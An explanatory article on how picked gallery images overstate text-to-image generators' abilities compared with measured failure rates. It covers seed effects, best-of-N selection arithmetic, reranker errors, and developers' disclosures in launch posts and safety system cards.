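# Judging image generators: picked examples versus measured failure rates

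## What does a picked example tell you, and what does a failure rate?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that makes an image from a written description, called the prompt. The first ones built on modern neural networks, in the mid-2010s, made images only 32 pixels on a side. By 2022 several systems, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which anybody could download, were making images of nearly photographic quality. Developers usually present a new generator through a gallery of its best images, each with its prompt underneath. A gallery shows what a generator can produce. To learn how often it produces such images, somebody has to run it on many prompts, decide whether each output is wrong and in what way, and count the results.

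### Why one prompt gives good and bad images

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The other large family, autoregressive models, builds a picture from a long sequence of small coded pieces and usually draws each piece at random from the likely candidates. Both involve chance, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. The same prompt gives different pictures with seeds 7 and 8, while running seed 7 twice should give the same picture.

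Chance affects whether an image is correct, as well as how it looks. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, found that each seed tends to put objects in particular parts of the frame, largely regardless of what the objects are. A seed that leads to a roomy two-by-two layout makes it easy to draw four of something, while one that crowds everything into a small area tends to leave objects out. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and prompts asking for two objects, one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 and another gave 3. Li and colleagues chose that pair to show the contrast, so their larger test is a better guide. They made 480 images with each of five seeds, using prompts that asked for four of some object, and had a second model count the objects. Accuracy ranged from 28.3% for the worst seed to 41.0% for the best.

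In practice, the same prompt and seed can produce different images. Operators group requests into batches because graphics processors (GPUs) work more efficiently that way, and the batch changes the order in which the processor adds up numbers. Rounding then makes the sums slightly different, and these differences can grow until they are visible. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) made images alone and inside batches, with prompt and seed unchanged, on six generators and three kinds of GPU. Repeating a run exactly gave identical pixels, but changing the batch altered nearly every image, except on one generator, whose images stayed the same in two of the three number formats tested. Most of the altered images were equally valid, but some were visibly worse, notably for prompts with digits and counters.

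Most commercial image generators, including the DALL-E and Nano Banana series, don't let users control the seed, according to *AtelierEval* (2026). Some systems also apply prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or rewords the user's prompt before the image model runs. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) drew repeated samples from three systems of this kind, and the rewriter ran afresh for every image, so the wording that reached the image model could vary along with the seed. Someone who doubts a published picture from a system without seed control cannot regenerate it and can only make new ones.

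### Can it ever, and how often?

One good image shows that a model can do something, but the model may do it only rarely. Measuring how often it does requires a count over a stated set of outputs.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Parti, an image generator built at Google. For the prompt "ten red apples", the eight images that a ranking system placed highest in one batch showed 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. Parti can draw ten apples, but it did so in only one of these eight images. A gallery with only that image would be truthful, but most readers would conclude that Parti can count to ten. If the list is in rank order, as it seems to be, a user who took the top image would have got eight apples.

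A wrong count is a failure mode, a recurring kind of error that can be named. Yu and colleagues catalogued many others in Parti. Colours bleed from one object to its neighbour, so baseballs turn yellow next to tennis balls. Objects that the prompt places on the left or right end up on either side more or less at random. Prompts for a plate with no bananas tend to produce bananas. A failure rate is the share of outputs that contain a defined error, over a stated set of prompts and seeds.

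The failure rate depends on every part of that definition. In the apple example, seven of the eight images fail if the count must be exactly ten, but three fail if being off by one is acceptable. The prompts matter at least as much. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number of objects 75.0% of the time when the prompt asked for two, 43.3% for three, 29.2% for four, 23.3% for five and 16.7% for six. The average over all five counts is 37.5%, but a test that asked only for pairs would have given the same generator 75.0%. A miscounting rate is therefore meaningful only if we know how many objects the prompts asked for, and what kind.

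The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to make several images per prompt and mark each one. *GenEval*, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, uses four images per prompt and an object-detection program that labels each image correct or incorrect and gives the reason. Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, scored 98% on prompts for a single object, 39% on counting and 15% on placing one object correctly relative to another. The best generators of 2026 do far better, but the gap between these scores helps explain how a gallery can mislead. A gallery of single objects would have shown only the task on which this model scored 98%.

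An average score can also mislead, because it hides variation between images. *TIQA* (2026), a study of the lettering inside generated images, reports both the mean and the spread across five images per prompt, each made with a different seed. Seedream 4.5 and Z-Image-Turbo often combined high averages with wide variation between seeds, while Stable Diffusion XL was worse on average but more consistent. When the spread is wide, a user who asks for one image still has a real chance of getting a poor one, even if the mean is high. The researchers therefore suggest also reporting the share of images that pass a fixed quality threshold. The remaining share is the failure rate.

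All of this concerns prompt alignment, which is whether an image shows what the prompt asked for, regardless of how good it looks. People judge the two differently. Yu and colleagues showed raters Parti's images next to real photographs that a search had retrieved for the same 1,000 captions. Raters found the real photographs more realistic in 54.8% of cases, but preferred Parti's images as a match to the caption in 55.2%. An image can also look good without matching its prompt, which is more dangerous for someone looking through a gallery. For example, a beautifully lit picture of nine apples looks like a success to anyone who doesn't count them, even if the prompt asked for a different number.

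### Where the picking happens

Cherry-picking means showing only outputs chosen for their quality. An uncurated sample is an output chosen without regard to quality, such as the first one or a random one. Best-of-N falls between the two. It shows the best of N images made for the same prompt, which tends to look better as N grows. If a second model chooses the image, this is called reranking. Parti generated 16 images per prompt, and another model ranked them by how well they matched the text. The first DALL-E used 512 images per prompt.

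Reranking makes it harder to label images honestly. Yu and colleagues present some of their figures as "non-cherry-picked", and no person chose those images, but each is the one the reranker scored highest out of 16. A user whose system makes a single image would see worse results on average. The reranker can also make mistakes. When the prompt asked for a plate without bananas, Parti did make some images with no bananas, but the reranker placed them very low.

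Picking an image from a batch is the most familiar kind of selection, but developers can also pick seeds. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) identified 65 "golden" seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for a faster relative, SDXL Turbo, then tested them on 10,000 other prompts. The golden seeds beat random ones on automatic measures of quality and of human preference. The paper's suggestion to use them is good practical advice. But a developer who ran a benchmark on golden seeds could truthfully say that every image was the first one made for its prompt, and still report a score that users with random seeds would not get.

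Picking at the level of the prompt is harder to spot, because the reader sees only the final wording. Yu and colleagues openly describe this process, which they call "growing the cherry tree". They try a prompt, look at the outputs, reword the prompt, and repeat until they get an impressive image. In their example, they wanted a sloth standing in front of a van with a cityscape painted on it, but Parti put the city in the background. They then asked for flowers on the van instead and got a strong, photorealistic image. A reader who saw only the flower version would not know that the city had failed.

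Sampler settings, the adjustable numbers that control how the image is drawn, give another opening. An important one is the strength of guidance, which Yu and colleagues write as

I = G(z) + λ(G(z, c) − G(z))

Here G(z) is the model's prediction from random input z with no prompt, G(z, c) is its prediction with the prompt c, and λ sets how far to push from the unprompted prediction towards the prompted one. At λ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted result. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, which usually improves prompt alignment. Somebody who tries several values of λ for every prompt and keeps the best picture has cherry-picked, even if they used a single seed. The number of denoising steps can be cherry-picked in the same way, so it helps when a paper shows each setting separately, as *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) does in its figures of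 samples made in 4 steps and in 50.

Last, a picked example may come from a different version of the model than the one the reader will use. Yu and colleagues trained Parti in four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the larger versions were much better at lettering on signs. OpenAI released two models to developers with *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026): Flare, the default for most uses, and Sunburst, which takes longer and is meant for detailed creative work. A picture made with Sunburst is weak evidence of what Flare will produce.

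### "Not cherry-picked"

Researchers worried about cherry-picked examples well before image generators could follow a prompt. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, included a caption saying that its samples were fair random draws, not cherry-picked. Much of the case for such models rested on how their pictures looked, so readers had reason to ask how the pictures were chosen.

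Later papers shortened the assurance to one word, "uncurated", and the better ones add a rule that a reader can check. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) shows uncurated samples made with seeds 0 to 11, or 0 to 17. Seeds that count up from zero leave little room for choosing among images. The authors still chose the prompts and settings, so the label covers only part of what can be picked. In 2026, Conde and colleagues, whose paper is about reproducibility and has no new generator to promote, still note under their examples that they chose the images without using any quality metric.

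Failure rates matter more as people make more images. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its models. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion. If 1% of those had some defined error, that would be 40 million faulty images a week, and at 0.1% it would be 4 million. Two generators with those failure rates could still fill equally good galleries of picked examples. Many of the faulty images would be drafts that people throw away, so fewer would end up being used.

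## How much can picking flatter an image generator?

Suppose a generator gets a certain prompt right with probability p, and every new image is an independent try. One image is wrong with probability 1 − p, so N images are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that a batch of N images has at least one good one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

A generator that succeeds one time in five has an 83% chance of at least one good image in a batch of eight. A generator that succeeds one time in ten has an 81% chance in a batch of 16. A developer who shows only the best image from each batch can make both look as if they succeed about four times in five. A 95% chance of at least one good image takes 14 tries at a success rate of 20%, 29 tries at 10% and 299 tries at 1%. Making 299 images is a small expense for a company about to launch a product.

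We can also use the formula to estimate the success rate from a picked image. Suppose a reader sees one good image and learns that it came from a batch of 16. If the success rate were 0.3%, such a batch would still contain a good image about one time in twenty, because 1 − 0.95^(1/16) ≈ 0.0032. So at the usual 5% level, the image doesn't rule out a success rate as low as 0.3%. It doesn't rule out 100% either, since the developer may have had 16 good images to choose from. If the reader also learns that the other 15 images were bad, the highest plausible rate drops to about 26%. For a batch of 512, the lower limit falls to 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. A "best of N" caption on a launch page at least lets a reader calculate the lower limit, while without N any rate above zero is possible.

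### When quality is a matter of degree

Many differences between images are matters of degree, such as how natural the light looks. Suppose each image has a quality score, and the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of N images is μ + σ·m, where

m = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integrand reflects that any of the N images can be the best one, with score x, if the other N − 1 all score lower. For eight images m is about 1.4, and for 16 it is about 1.8. An image 1.4 standard deviations above the mean is better than 92% of all images, so a user would match or beat a typical best-of-8 picture about once in 13 tries.

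| Images per prompt | Chance of a good image if p = 1% | If p = 10% | If p = 20% | Expected best image, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 34% | 59% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 8% | 57% | 83% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 15% | 81% | 97% | 1.8 |
| 32 | 28% | 97% | over 99% | 2.1 |
| 512 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 3.0 |

The gain grows slowly with N but in direct proportion to σ, so picking helps erratic generators most and can reverse a ranking. Suppose generator A averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and generator B averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10. A user who makes one image is better off with A. But in a gallery where each picture is the best of 16 images, A would average about 79 and B about 83.

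### Choosing from 512 candidates

The first DALL-E, from 2021, is a good example of picking with a large N. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) made 512 images for each caption by default, ranked them with CLIP, a second model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept the top one. When they varied the number of candidates, two automatic measures of quality improved clearly up to 32 images and only slowly after that. Similarly, in the normal calculation, 32 images provide about two thirds of the gain from 512.

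Human raters also saw reranked images when they compared DALL-E with an earlier system, DF-GAN. Each DALL-E image was the one CLIP ranked best out of 512. The majority of raters found DALL-E's image more realistic for 90.0% of captions and a better match to the caption for 93.3%. Some of that margin must come from the reranking, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), showed the top 32 of 512 images (6%) for each caption, as ranked by CLIP. OpenAI disclosed this, said it had picked by hand only for thumbnails and standalone images, and wrote that reranking can have "a dramatic impact on sample quality". If quality were normally distributed and CLIP ranked it perfectly, the average image shown would be about 2 standard deviations above the mean of all 512, and the weakest would be about 1.5 above.

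### The picker makes mistakes

The formula gives the chance that the batch contains a good image. A person or a program still has to find it, and programs often fail to. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) tested two verifiers, models that accept or reject an image, on images from the generator Z-Image-Turbo. A small specialised model accepted 90% of the correct images and 11% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text, accepted 97% of the correct images but also 54% of the wrong ones.

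If a is the share of correct images that a verifier accepts and b is the share of wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule an accepted image is correct with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For a prompt with p = 20%, about 67% of the images the specialised verifier accepts would be correct, compared with 31% of those Qwen accepts. Letting Qwen choose would therefore gain 11 percentage points over showing a random image, however many images the generator made.

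In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a single image from the base generator was correct for 41.3% of prompts. When a vision-language model picked from 16 images, its pick was correct for 58.8% of prompts, and with 32 images this rose to only 60.3%. If every prompt had the same 41.3% success rate and the picker never made a mistake, picking from 16 images would give a correct one for more than 99.9% of prompts.

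Part of this gap arises because prompts differ in difficulty. An average of 41.3% can include some prompts that the generator nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always gets wrong, and extra tries do little for either kind. The rest comes from the picker's mistakes. The study also tested a version of the generator that had gone through reinforcement learning (RL), further training that rewards correct images. One image from the RL version was correct for 68.1% of prompts, which beat the image picked as the best of 16 from the base version. The researchers attribute the base version's deficit mainly to the picker, although on prompts about position the batch often had no correct image. People who checked the images also favoured the RL version. On the 96 prompts where they judged only one of the two images correct, it was the RL image 59 times.

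A person choosing carefully by eye should miss fewer good images than these programs do, so I expect a hand-picked gallery to come closer to the formula than an automatically reranked one.

Programs that pick images also have biases, and a test that uses the same program to pick and to grade will reward images that match them. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". Several verifiers each picked an image, and ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, then scored all the picks. ImageReward's own pick contained a banana but got by far the highest score.

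Gains from retrying can also be mistaken for skill. Agent systems steer a generator through several attempts at the same prompt, and their developers compare them with a single attempt by the generator alone. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* compared the published scores of such systems with those of a plain procedure of retrying and selecting. OctoT2I's reported GenEval score of 0.96 fell within the plain procedure's margin of error. Gen-Pilot scored far below the plain procedure, and GEMS scored above it. These comparisons depend on which generator the plain procedure uses, but they suggest that at least some of the agent systems' gains come from the extra tries.

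### Picking the prompt as well

Developers choose which prompts to show, which adds to the effect of choosing among images. Suppose a generator succeeds on only 2% of images, whatever the prompt, and a developer makes eight images for each of 100 prompts. About 15 of the prompts will yield at least one good image (1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15), enough for a gallery of ten. A user who made one image for each of those ten prompts would get, on average, 0.2 good ones.

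Prompts vary in difficulty, so each has its own p, and the expected number of prompts worth showing is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all of them. Easy prompts are more likely to make it into the gallery, so a gallery flatters a generator through easy prompts as well as lucky images. Running the gallery's prompts again with new seeds would expose the luck, but finding out whether the prompts were easy requires testing prompts that the developer didn't choose.

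Each new phrasing of a prompt gives a developer another chance at a good image. OpenAI reported that DALL-E's success on prompts with several objects depended on the phrasing, and that other phrasings with the same meaning often gave no correct images. One of its test prompts asked for a hedgehog with a hat, gloves, shirt and trousers, each in a different colour.

### The cherry tree

The Parti paper gives the clearest first-hand account of this process, which Yu and colleagues named "growing the cherry tree". Google did not release Parti, so readers could not try this themselves. The paper shows one search as a branching diagram, with the best and worst of the eight top-ranked images for every prompt.

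The search starts with separate descriptions of a sloth and a van and adds details to each. The early results are good, although the worst sloth has two books and an odd bow tie. With more details, one sloth has two left arms and one picture has no van. When the two full descriptions are combined, even the best image leaves out the van, and the paper calls the worst "a confused mess". Specifying that the sloth is a few feet in front of the van produces cartoonish images, with the painted cityscape behind the van.

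The researchers then try several changes to the prompt. Swapping the cityscape for flowers works, as described earlier. When the van and the word "photo" move to the front of the prompt, the sloth has no quarterstaff, even in the best image. Dropping the request for a photograph fixes some perspective problems, but the city still isn't on the van. The best ink sketch with flowers succeeds, but in the worst one the van has a cowboy hat and a sloth's arm holding the quarterstaff.

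Parti made 16 images for each of the diagram's ten or more prompts, so the search covered at least 160 images. Showing the worst image next to the best is unusually candid, but the "worst" image was still one of the eight the reranker ranked highest. A user who got one random image per prompt would probably get worse results than the diagram suggests.

In Parti's batch for ten red apples, one of the eight top-ranked images had the right number. If one image in eight were right in general, a developer would find a correct picture to publish in 88% of batches of 16. The true rate for a random image is probably lower, since the reranker seems to help with counting. For "five red apples", the six highest-ranked images all had five, while the counts further down ranged from four to six. The estimate is also imprecise, because one success in eight is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.6%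 to 47%.

The paper also has a list of limitations with 19 headings, illustrated with images that the researchers call "non-cherries". Besides the failures already mentioned, it covers these:

- Familiar arrangements are hard to override. Prompts for a horse riding an astronaut kept producing the astronaut on the horse. The researchers had to drop the word "riding" and ask for a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders, and most of the resulting images were still wrong.
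- Words with two meanings tend to go to the more common one. A football flying over "a Lincoln" flew over a statue of Abraham Lincoln, and the car appeared only when the prompt mentioned a car.
- Parti confused words with things. Asked to write "Fly an airplane" on a wall, it sometimes drew an aeroplane.
- Details spread between similar subjects. When a prompt described a cream-coloured dog and a white cat with black-tipped ears, the features ended up on the wrong animal.
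- Counting was reliable up to about seven objects of one kind, but it failed almost completely when a prompt gave counts for two kinds, such as two baseballs and three tennis balls.

Yu and colleagues say all these errors become more likely as prompts get more complex. They also note that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001 that arranged 3D models into scenes, could handle counting, negation and position precisely, though it could depict far less.

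This list was a real advance on the galleries of its time, but it describes a 2022 model and is not a guide to current ones. Like a gallery, it is a biased sample, though it makes the model look worse rather than better. The non-cherries often came from low in the ranking, and for many of the same prompts Parti also made good images that ranked highly. The list shows that Parti made each kind of error, but it gives no rates except in a few remarks, such as the one on counting.

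### How much depends on the seed

The calculations so far treat each seed as a fair draw, but with older generators some seeds were better than others across many prompts. The largest study of this is *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, from 2024, which made about 46 million images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, using the same 1,024 seeds for 22,512 prompts. It scored each seed by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and seeds that did well on one set of 10,000 prompts also tended to do well on another.

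Some seeds often produced greyscale images, and others produced large areas of sky or a border around the frame. A classifier was more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of the 1,024 seeds had produced an image. Switching seeds partway through the denoising hardly changed the image, so the seed's effect comes from the initial noise.

The gap between 21.60 and 31.97 is itself a picked result, since it compares the best and worst of 1,024 seeds. The practical gain was much smaller. On new prompts, the study's golden seeds improved the FID of Stable Diffusion 2.0 only from 19.33 to 19.05, and that of SDXL Turbo from 24.86 to 24.21. Random seeds, at 19.33, scored better than the best single seed, at 21.60. This is probably mainly because FID is better when images are varied, and using one seed for every prompt repeats the same layout and tint thousands of times.

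The seed mattered more for correctness. When Li and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects, the best and worst of the five seeds they tested differed by 12.7 points. The gap was wider on kinds of objects not used in that comparison, with 17.5% for the lowest seed and 38.3% for the highest, though these figures rest on only 120 images per seed. The researchers then ranked 100 seeds separately for each count from two to six. Using the top three raised the share of correct counts from 37.5% to 43.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from 34.3% to 40.3% for another generator, PixArt-α. Stable Diffusion improved from 43.3% to 62.5% for three objects but got slightly worse for two and five.

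Newer studies instead measure how much the average score on a whole benchmark changes when it is rerun with other seeds, and they find very little change. *Images Talk Back* (2026) ran GenEval's 553 prompts with six seeds each and found a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0033, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who ran the benchmark six times and reported the best run would gain about 0.4 percentage points. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) ran three generators ten times each and also found small spreads. The generator LlamaGen's score for following long prompts varied by 0.34 points, while the paper's new method raised its average by 5.1 points.

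These results fit with the older ones because good and bad draws largely cancel out over the hundreds of prompts in a benchmark run, while a gallery keeps only the good ones. Reporting the best run still matters when the claimed improvement is tiny. In the same study, the new method raised the score of another generator, STAR, from 70.28 to 70.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of ten ordinary runs should beat the average by about 0.18, so picking the best run could raise the score more than the method did.

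Fixing the seed doesn't entirely prevent retries either. Conde and colleagues found that the batch, the numerical precision and the GPU also affect the image, so someone could keep rerunning seed 0 under different conditions, publish the best result and truthfully report the seed as 0.

In some recent generators, the seed has less influence than the formulas assume. Distillation trains a model to make an image in a few steps instead of dozens, and *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that different seeds in such models may give very similar images for the same prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows this for SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell], and finds that adjusting the initial noise restores some of the variety. When the images for a prompt are nearly identical, σ is small, and the best of 16 is hardly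 better than the first. A developer who wants to flatter such a generator would gain more from trying more prompts than from trying more seeds.

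## What do developers show and disclose when they release a model?

To judge a picked image, a reader needs to know how many images the developer made to get it. Launch pages rarely give that number. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it gave the number for some of the pictures in captions such as "Best of 8".

### "Best of 8"

OpenAI published its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), in many languages. In June 2026 the Finnish edition, *Esittelyssä 4o-kuvan luonti* (2025), still had eleven of these captions. The table lists them with the lowest success rate that fits each one at the 5% significance level, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

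| What the image shows | Caption | Lowest success rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Woman writing a long text on a glass whiteboard | Best of 8 | 0.6% |
| The same scene as a selfie, with a high five | Best of 8 | 0.6% |
| Two witches reading a pole covered in street signs | Best of ~8 | 0.6% |
| Photo of a cat, with a detective hat and monocle added | Best of 1 | 5% |
| The cat in a video game, with a health bar and minimap | Best of 1 | 5% |
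| The same game in a wider view of a steampunk Manhattan | Best of 2 | 2.5% |
| The game's menu, with equipment and quests | Best of 8 | 0.6% |
| Grid of 16 different objects | Best of 5 | 1.0% |
| Labelled drawing of a vehicle with triangular wheels | Best of ~16 | 0.3% |
| That vehicle in a photo taken in New York | Best of ~16 | 0.3% |
| Poster with a sculpture and three lines of text | Best of 1 | 5% |

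OpenAI made about 74 images to get these 11, or nearly seven for each one shown. The simple edits to the cat worked the first time, while the whiteboard, the street signs and the labelled vehicle took 8 or 16 tries. So the captions give a rough idea of which tasks were hard for the model, information that an ordinary gallery leaves out.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Its example, a grid of 16 objects, was the best of five images. The model could evidently produce such a grid, but a user who generated only one might well have found a mistake in it.

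A caption would be more useful if it explained when OpenAI stopped generating images. The counts of 8 and 16 look like fixed-size batches from which somebody chose a favourite, in which case all 16 vehicle drawings might have been acceptable. The counts of 2 and 5 look more like somebody kept trying until an image was good enough. If OpenAI did that for the vehicle and needed 16 tries, the success rate was probably below 18%, because a higher rate would have produced a good image sooner at least 95% of the time. The "~" signs suggest that people estimated some of the counts afterwards, so there may have been no fixed procedure.

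A "Best of 1" caption means that the developer didn't pick the image from several attempts at the same prompt, but the developer may still have picked the prompt because it worked. A company that tries 50 prompts and publishes three that worked the first time can truthfully write "Best of 1" under each. Three first-try successes would rule out a success rate below about 37%, at 95% confidence, if all three prompts were equally hard and OpenAI had chosen them before seeing any results.

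Most of the pictures in the post had no caption of this kind, so a reader can't tell how many tries each one took. These pictures included ten photorealistic scenes shown with their prompts, such as Karl Marx hurrying through a mall car park with shopping bags, and more than 30 images credited to named creators.

Most of this partial disclosure was gone by September 2026. The English page had a notice calling it outdated, and only one of its eleven captions was left, the "Best of 1" under the poster. The Korean edition, OpenAI's *4o 이미지 생성 소개* (2025), was in the same state in early December. The prompts for the other ten captions had disappeared too, so OpenAI was probably trimming the whole page rather than targeting the counts. But a new reader now sees only the most flattering caption. The trimmed page also omits the one specific fault described in the Finnish edition, that the model sometimes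 cropped posters and other long images too tightly. Only a general statement that the model isn't perfect remains.

### Running the old examples again

OpenAI released its next major image model, GPT Image 1.5, in December 2025. In the launch post, *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), it wrote that it had rerun many examples from the March launch and that "results remain imperfect". It showed some new images beside the old model's images for the same prompts.

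Rerunning old examples is a better test than choosing new ones. OpenAI picked the March prompts because they suited the earlier model, so they can't have been chosen to suit the later one. But OpenAI didn't list the examples it reran, or count how many got better, stayed the same or got worse. It also didn't say how many tries it made for each image. Comparing the best of eight tries from the old model with a first try from the new one would understate the improvement, and the reverse would exaggerate it.

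Some of the December examples are at least easy to check. One prompt asked for a grid of 36 objects, row by row, so a reader can mark each cell right or wrong. The prompt includes the typos "grid grid" and "baththub", which suggests nobody spent long polishing it. Another prompt asked for a newspaper article that preserved every number in a supplied text, including a table with 20 percentages. Anyone who compared the two would notice a misprint. These pictures are more informative than an atmospheric street scene, which has no agreed right answer.

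The frankest caption was under a poster of deep-sea creatures at different depths. OpenAI wrote in *Nowość* (2025), the Polish edition of the post, that the poster still had scientific inaccuracies and that about 70% of it was correct. It also said the new version was livelier and no longer cropped too early, the fault it had listed in March.

The 70% is OpenAI's own estimate of how much of one image's content is correct, not the share of posters that come out right. Someone who needs an accurate classroom poster would count this one as a failure. If most posters were about 70% correct, the failure rate for that user would be close to 100%, even though each poster looked good.

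### When the product checks its own images

ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has an "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode. In thinking mode, a reasoning model plans the picture and can search the web. If that model also makes several candidates and delivers only the best, then the product itself does the kind of best-of-N selection used to choose gallery images.

OpenAI has partly described how its system produces images. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, says that thinking mode can make several images from one prompt and uses reasoning and tools to improve the final image. *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), OpenAI's post for developers, says the system can "generate variations, and self-check". An earlier version of the post said it could "check its own work".

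The several images may be a set that all goes to the user, such as a storyboard, rather than rival candidates. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which describes such a set. A user can ask for up to eight outputs that share characters and objects and "sequentially build on one another". OpenAI states that the system checks its images, but not what happens to an image that fails the check. Presumably the system corrects it or tries again. Google gives more detail about its own generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. Its developer documentation says the model makes up to two interim images to test the composition before it delivers the final one.

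A system that retries until an image passes its own check is doing best-of-N selection, but outsiders can't see N. If a product paired a generator that is right 20% of the time with the specialised verifier from the previous section and allowed unlimited retries, it would deliver a correct image about 67% of the time. Even an honest label such as "first output, not cherry-picked" therefore doesn't guarantee that the system discarded nothing.

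Hidden selection of this kind doesn't mislead users as a gallery does, because they get the benefit of it. If the product always makes four images and delivers the best one, a best-of-four picture is a fair sample of its output. The picture misleads only people who use a version without the check, and there are many of them. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* listed images with thinking only for the Plus, Pro and Business plans, while ordinary image generation was available to everybody. OpenAI said it had illustrated the whole launch post with the model's own images, but didn't say whether it had made them in instant or thinking mode. Anyone measuring a failure rate therefore has to record the mode as well as the model.

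Sets of images need their own failure rate. If each of eight storyboard panels has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all eight will be right only 66% of the time. That figure would change if errors carried over from one panel to the next, and a gallery of single panels wouldn't show how often a full set is right.

OpenAI said Images 2.0 could still struggle with tasks that need a precise physical model of the world, such as origami guides and Rubik's Cubes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. PetaPixel adds very dense textures and detailed diagrams, which may need extra review. Someone making an origami guide therefore knows to check it, but without failure rates they don't know whether to expect one bad guide in three or one in fifty.

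Press coverage seldom supplies the missing information. PetaPixel credits all the images in its article to OpenAI, so its readers saw the same selection as readers of the launch post. The Decoder tried its own prompt, a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger, and found that both modes handled it well. This result is better evidence because OpenAI didn't choose the prompt, but it covers only one prompt.

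### A table for safety, adjectives for quality

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, its post no longer included counts or a section on limitations. The post describes the improvements in comparative terms, saying that lighting is more natural, the model follows editing instructions more reliably, and earlier changes are "more likely to stay consistent" over a long conversation. Videos, each made up of several images, illustrate the editing claims, and a customer praises the model for leaving alone what shouldn't change. The only performance figure is for speed, with delays up to 50% shorter than with Images 2.0.

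Phrases such as "more likely" and "more reliably" mean that, over some set of edits, a larger share came out right than before. OpenAI may well have measured this, but without both figures a reader can't tell whether the share rose from 60% to 90% or from 98% to 99%.

The post does give readers one way to check whether a picture was a lucky result. Users can now share the prompt along with an image, and OpenAI linked to a popular prompt for 1980s portraits that readers could run themselves.

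On the same day, OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which takes a much more careful approach to a different question, how the system handles attempts to make images that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce such images, for example ones involving sexual content, hate or violence. It ran them through the whole system, including the filters on prompts and finished images, and used an automated evaluation to sort the results into three outcomes whose shares add up to 100%.

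| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Unsafe, but blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

The last row qualifies as a failure rate because it has a defined error and a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI compared the models with a McNemar test, which suits models that answer the same prompts because it uses only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. Neither the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% nor the fall from 1.64% to 1.41% was statistically significant, as OpenAI states directly under the results. It also warns that it did not adjust for making many comparisons, that the automatic labels may contain errors, and that the prompts are much more hostile than normal use.

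The results by category show why these warnings matter. For extremism, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models. OpenAI gives no counts for the categories, but the extremism percentages fit a set of as few as 39 prompts, so the whole improvement could be one image. The sexual content percentages fit as few as 193 prompts, and with that many, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst would mean going from four images to one. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the rate rose from 2.45% to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare. OpenAI reports this rise and notes that it isn't significant.

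Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden image, so the test didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, which is the safety failure most users are likely to encounter.

The earlier card for Images 2.0 was better in one respect, because OpenAI gave raw counts. In instant mode the model produced 3,112 images, and a grading model marked 685 (22.0%) as breaking the rules, by consensus over ten judgements. The filters caught 658 of those, leaving 27 that would have reached a user, or 0.87% of all the images. Readers can use these counts to calculate that the margin of error on the 0.87% runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

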